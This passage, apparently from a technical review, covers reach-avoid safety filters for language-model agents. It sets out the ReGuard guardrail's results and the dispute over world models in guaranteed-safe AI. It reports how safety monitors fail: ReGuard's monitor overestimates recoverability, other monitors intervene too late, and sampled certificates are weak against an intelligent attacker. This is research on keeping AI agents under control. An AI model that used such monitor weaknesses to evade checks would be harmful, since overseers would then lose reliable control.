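where h and m refer to the next state, z' describes that state, and γ = 0.99. The second term is the earlier reach-avoid update with its signs reversed. Mixing in the first term ensures that the equation has only one solution. For a known deterministic system, it also makes the exact solution cautious, because min{h, m} is never larger than the expression it is mixed with.

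For tasks that only require avoiding failure, the corresponding formula is

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) m + γ min{ m, max over a' of Q(z', a') }.

Here the extra term makes the exact solution too optimistic. Suppose m is 1 until an unavoidable failure and −1 afterwards. With γ = 0.99, Q is positive if the failure is 70 or more steps away.

Both formulas have the agent choose its best action, but neither takes a minimum over what the environment might do, so neither includes an opponent. Pandya and colleagues mention the worst-case version but treat each text description as if it identified a single state.

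The main test uses a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must pass two fixed obstacles. At each step, the controller reads a text description of the scene and chooses left, straight or right.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Myopic, privileged labels | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Myopic, labels from a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
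| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

The privileged controller learned from the car's exact position and heading instead of text. Most of its failures probably came from starting states where a crash was already unavoidable. The myopic controllers learned from a score for each action, based either on the privileged controller's choices or on a language model's judgement. The last five models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no training for this task.

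ReGuard drove almost as well as the privileged controller, but its monitor was much less reliable. The monitor approved 44 per cent of the actions after which ReGuard's own recovery policy failed. It therefore greatly overestimated how often ReGuard could recover, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to supervise other Llama models without retraining it, and it produced more successful runs than the alternatives. One alternative was a monitor that stopped the simulation when it predicted that the next step would cause a failure. This gave the lowest failure rate, but the car reached its goal no more often than without supervision. Replacing the stop with a myopic recovery policy barely helped, because the monitor intervened too late for any policy to avoid the obstacle.

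In a second environment, an agent had to bring a shopping cart within a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, and three smaller Llama models each succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few to establish a difference between the models. The problem also has a simple exact solution, since an agent with r removals left can meet the budget if and only if the total without the r most expensive items is at most $50. If someone else could add items, the agent would have to save some removals for them, as the docking robot saves charge for cancelled moves.

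In the third environment, the guardrail gave written advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. The privileged controller supplied the guardrail with the correct steering action, so the test measured persuasion rather than the ability to find a safe action. When ReGuard advised only in moments it classified as dangerous, the success rate rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. With a driver that did the opposite of what it was advised unless the advice sounded urgent, the rate rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent.

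The learned version keeps some of the structure of a reach-avoid controller. The monitor accounts for long-term consequences, it is trained together with the recovery policy, and the same filter works for different agents. But it has no guarantee, as Pandya and colleagues acknowledge, because nothing proves that the sign of Q is correct. In the advice test, the software also combines the Q-values with the base model's word scores and then samples, so even a perfect Q would not ensure that the agent gives the safest advice. Pandya and colleagues suggest adding statistical guarantees after training, but these would have the same weakness against an intelligent attacker as the sampled certificates described earlier.

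### The dispute over world models

All these methods depend on a model or simulator. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI, which combines a world model, a specification and a verifier, doubt that anyone can build an adequate model of an open environment.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but this did not prove that the landing would succeed. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions. He also argues that the most serious AI threats involve people and other living organisms, which are too complex to simulate. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body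 has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, he adds, engineers would lack the data to describe its starting state.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that a proof based on a world model moves the problem to whether the model matches reality, so he would prefer engineers to work directly on identifying threats.

Proponents answer that a model can be reliable without being exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This prediction can be correct even if the model cannot predict the exact temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to be dangerous,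 sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But this argument does not show that people could inspect or check such a model.

Proponents also point to narrow applications, such as DNA synthesisers that cannot produce certain pathogens. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, says in the discussion of Ammann's reply that such a machine could check each sequence against a list approved by a biosafety board. It would not need to simulate a human body, but the only guarantee would be that it follows the list. Another participant asks how anyone could build a conservative model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

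For recoverability, the answer depends largely on the home set. In the shared report, a conservative model lets the colleague write anything in any unlocked paragraph at any time. This requires no assumptions about the colleague's psychology and still leaves the agent useful moves. But if home also required that no client has been misled, a conservative model would have to allow a client to misunderstand any message, and the agent's only winning strategy would be to send nothing.

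The proponents' approach is therefore plausible for files and databases that an organisation controls, but the critics' objections are strong where the home set depends on what people believe. Hatfield-Dodds's point applies even to files. If saving the report also emails it to subscribers, a model that omits the emails is not conservative, however much freedom it gives the colleague. Engineers have to find such effects by examining the actual system.

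Proponents can also accept a small probability that the model is wrong. Under the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound of Dalrymple and colleagues, 99 per cent reliability over 1,000 tool calls requires an error rate of at most about one in 100,000 per call. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 independent test calls without a model error. Like acceptance tests for a machine, these tests would not cover situations that an opponent creates deliberately.
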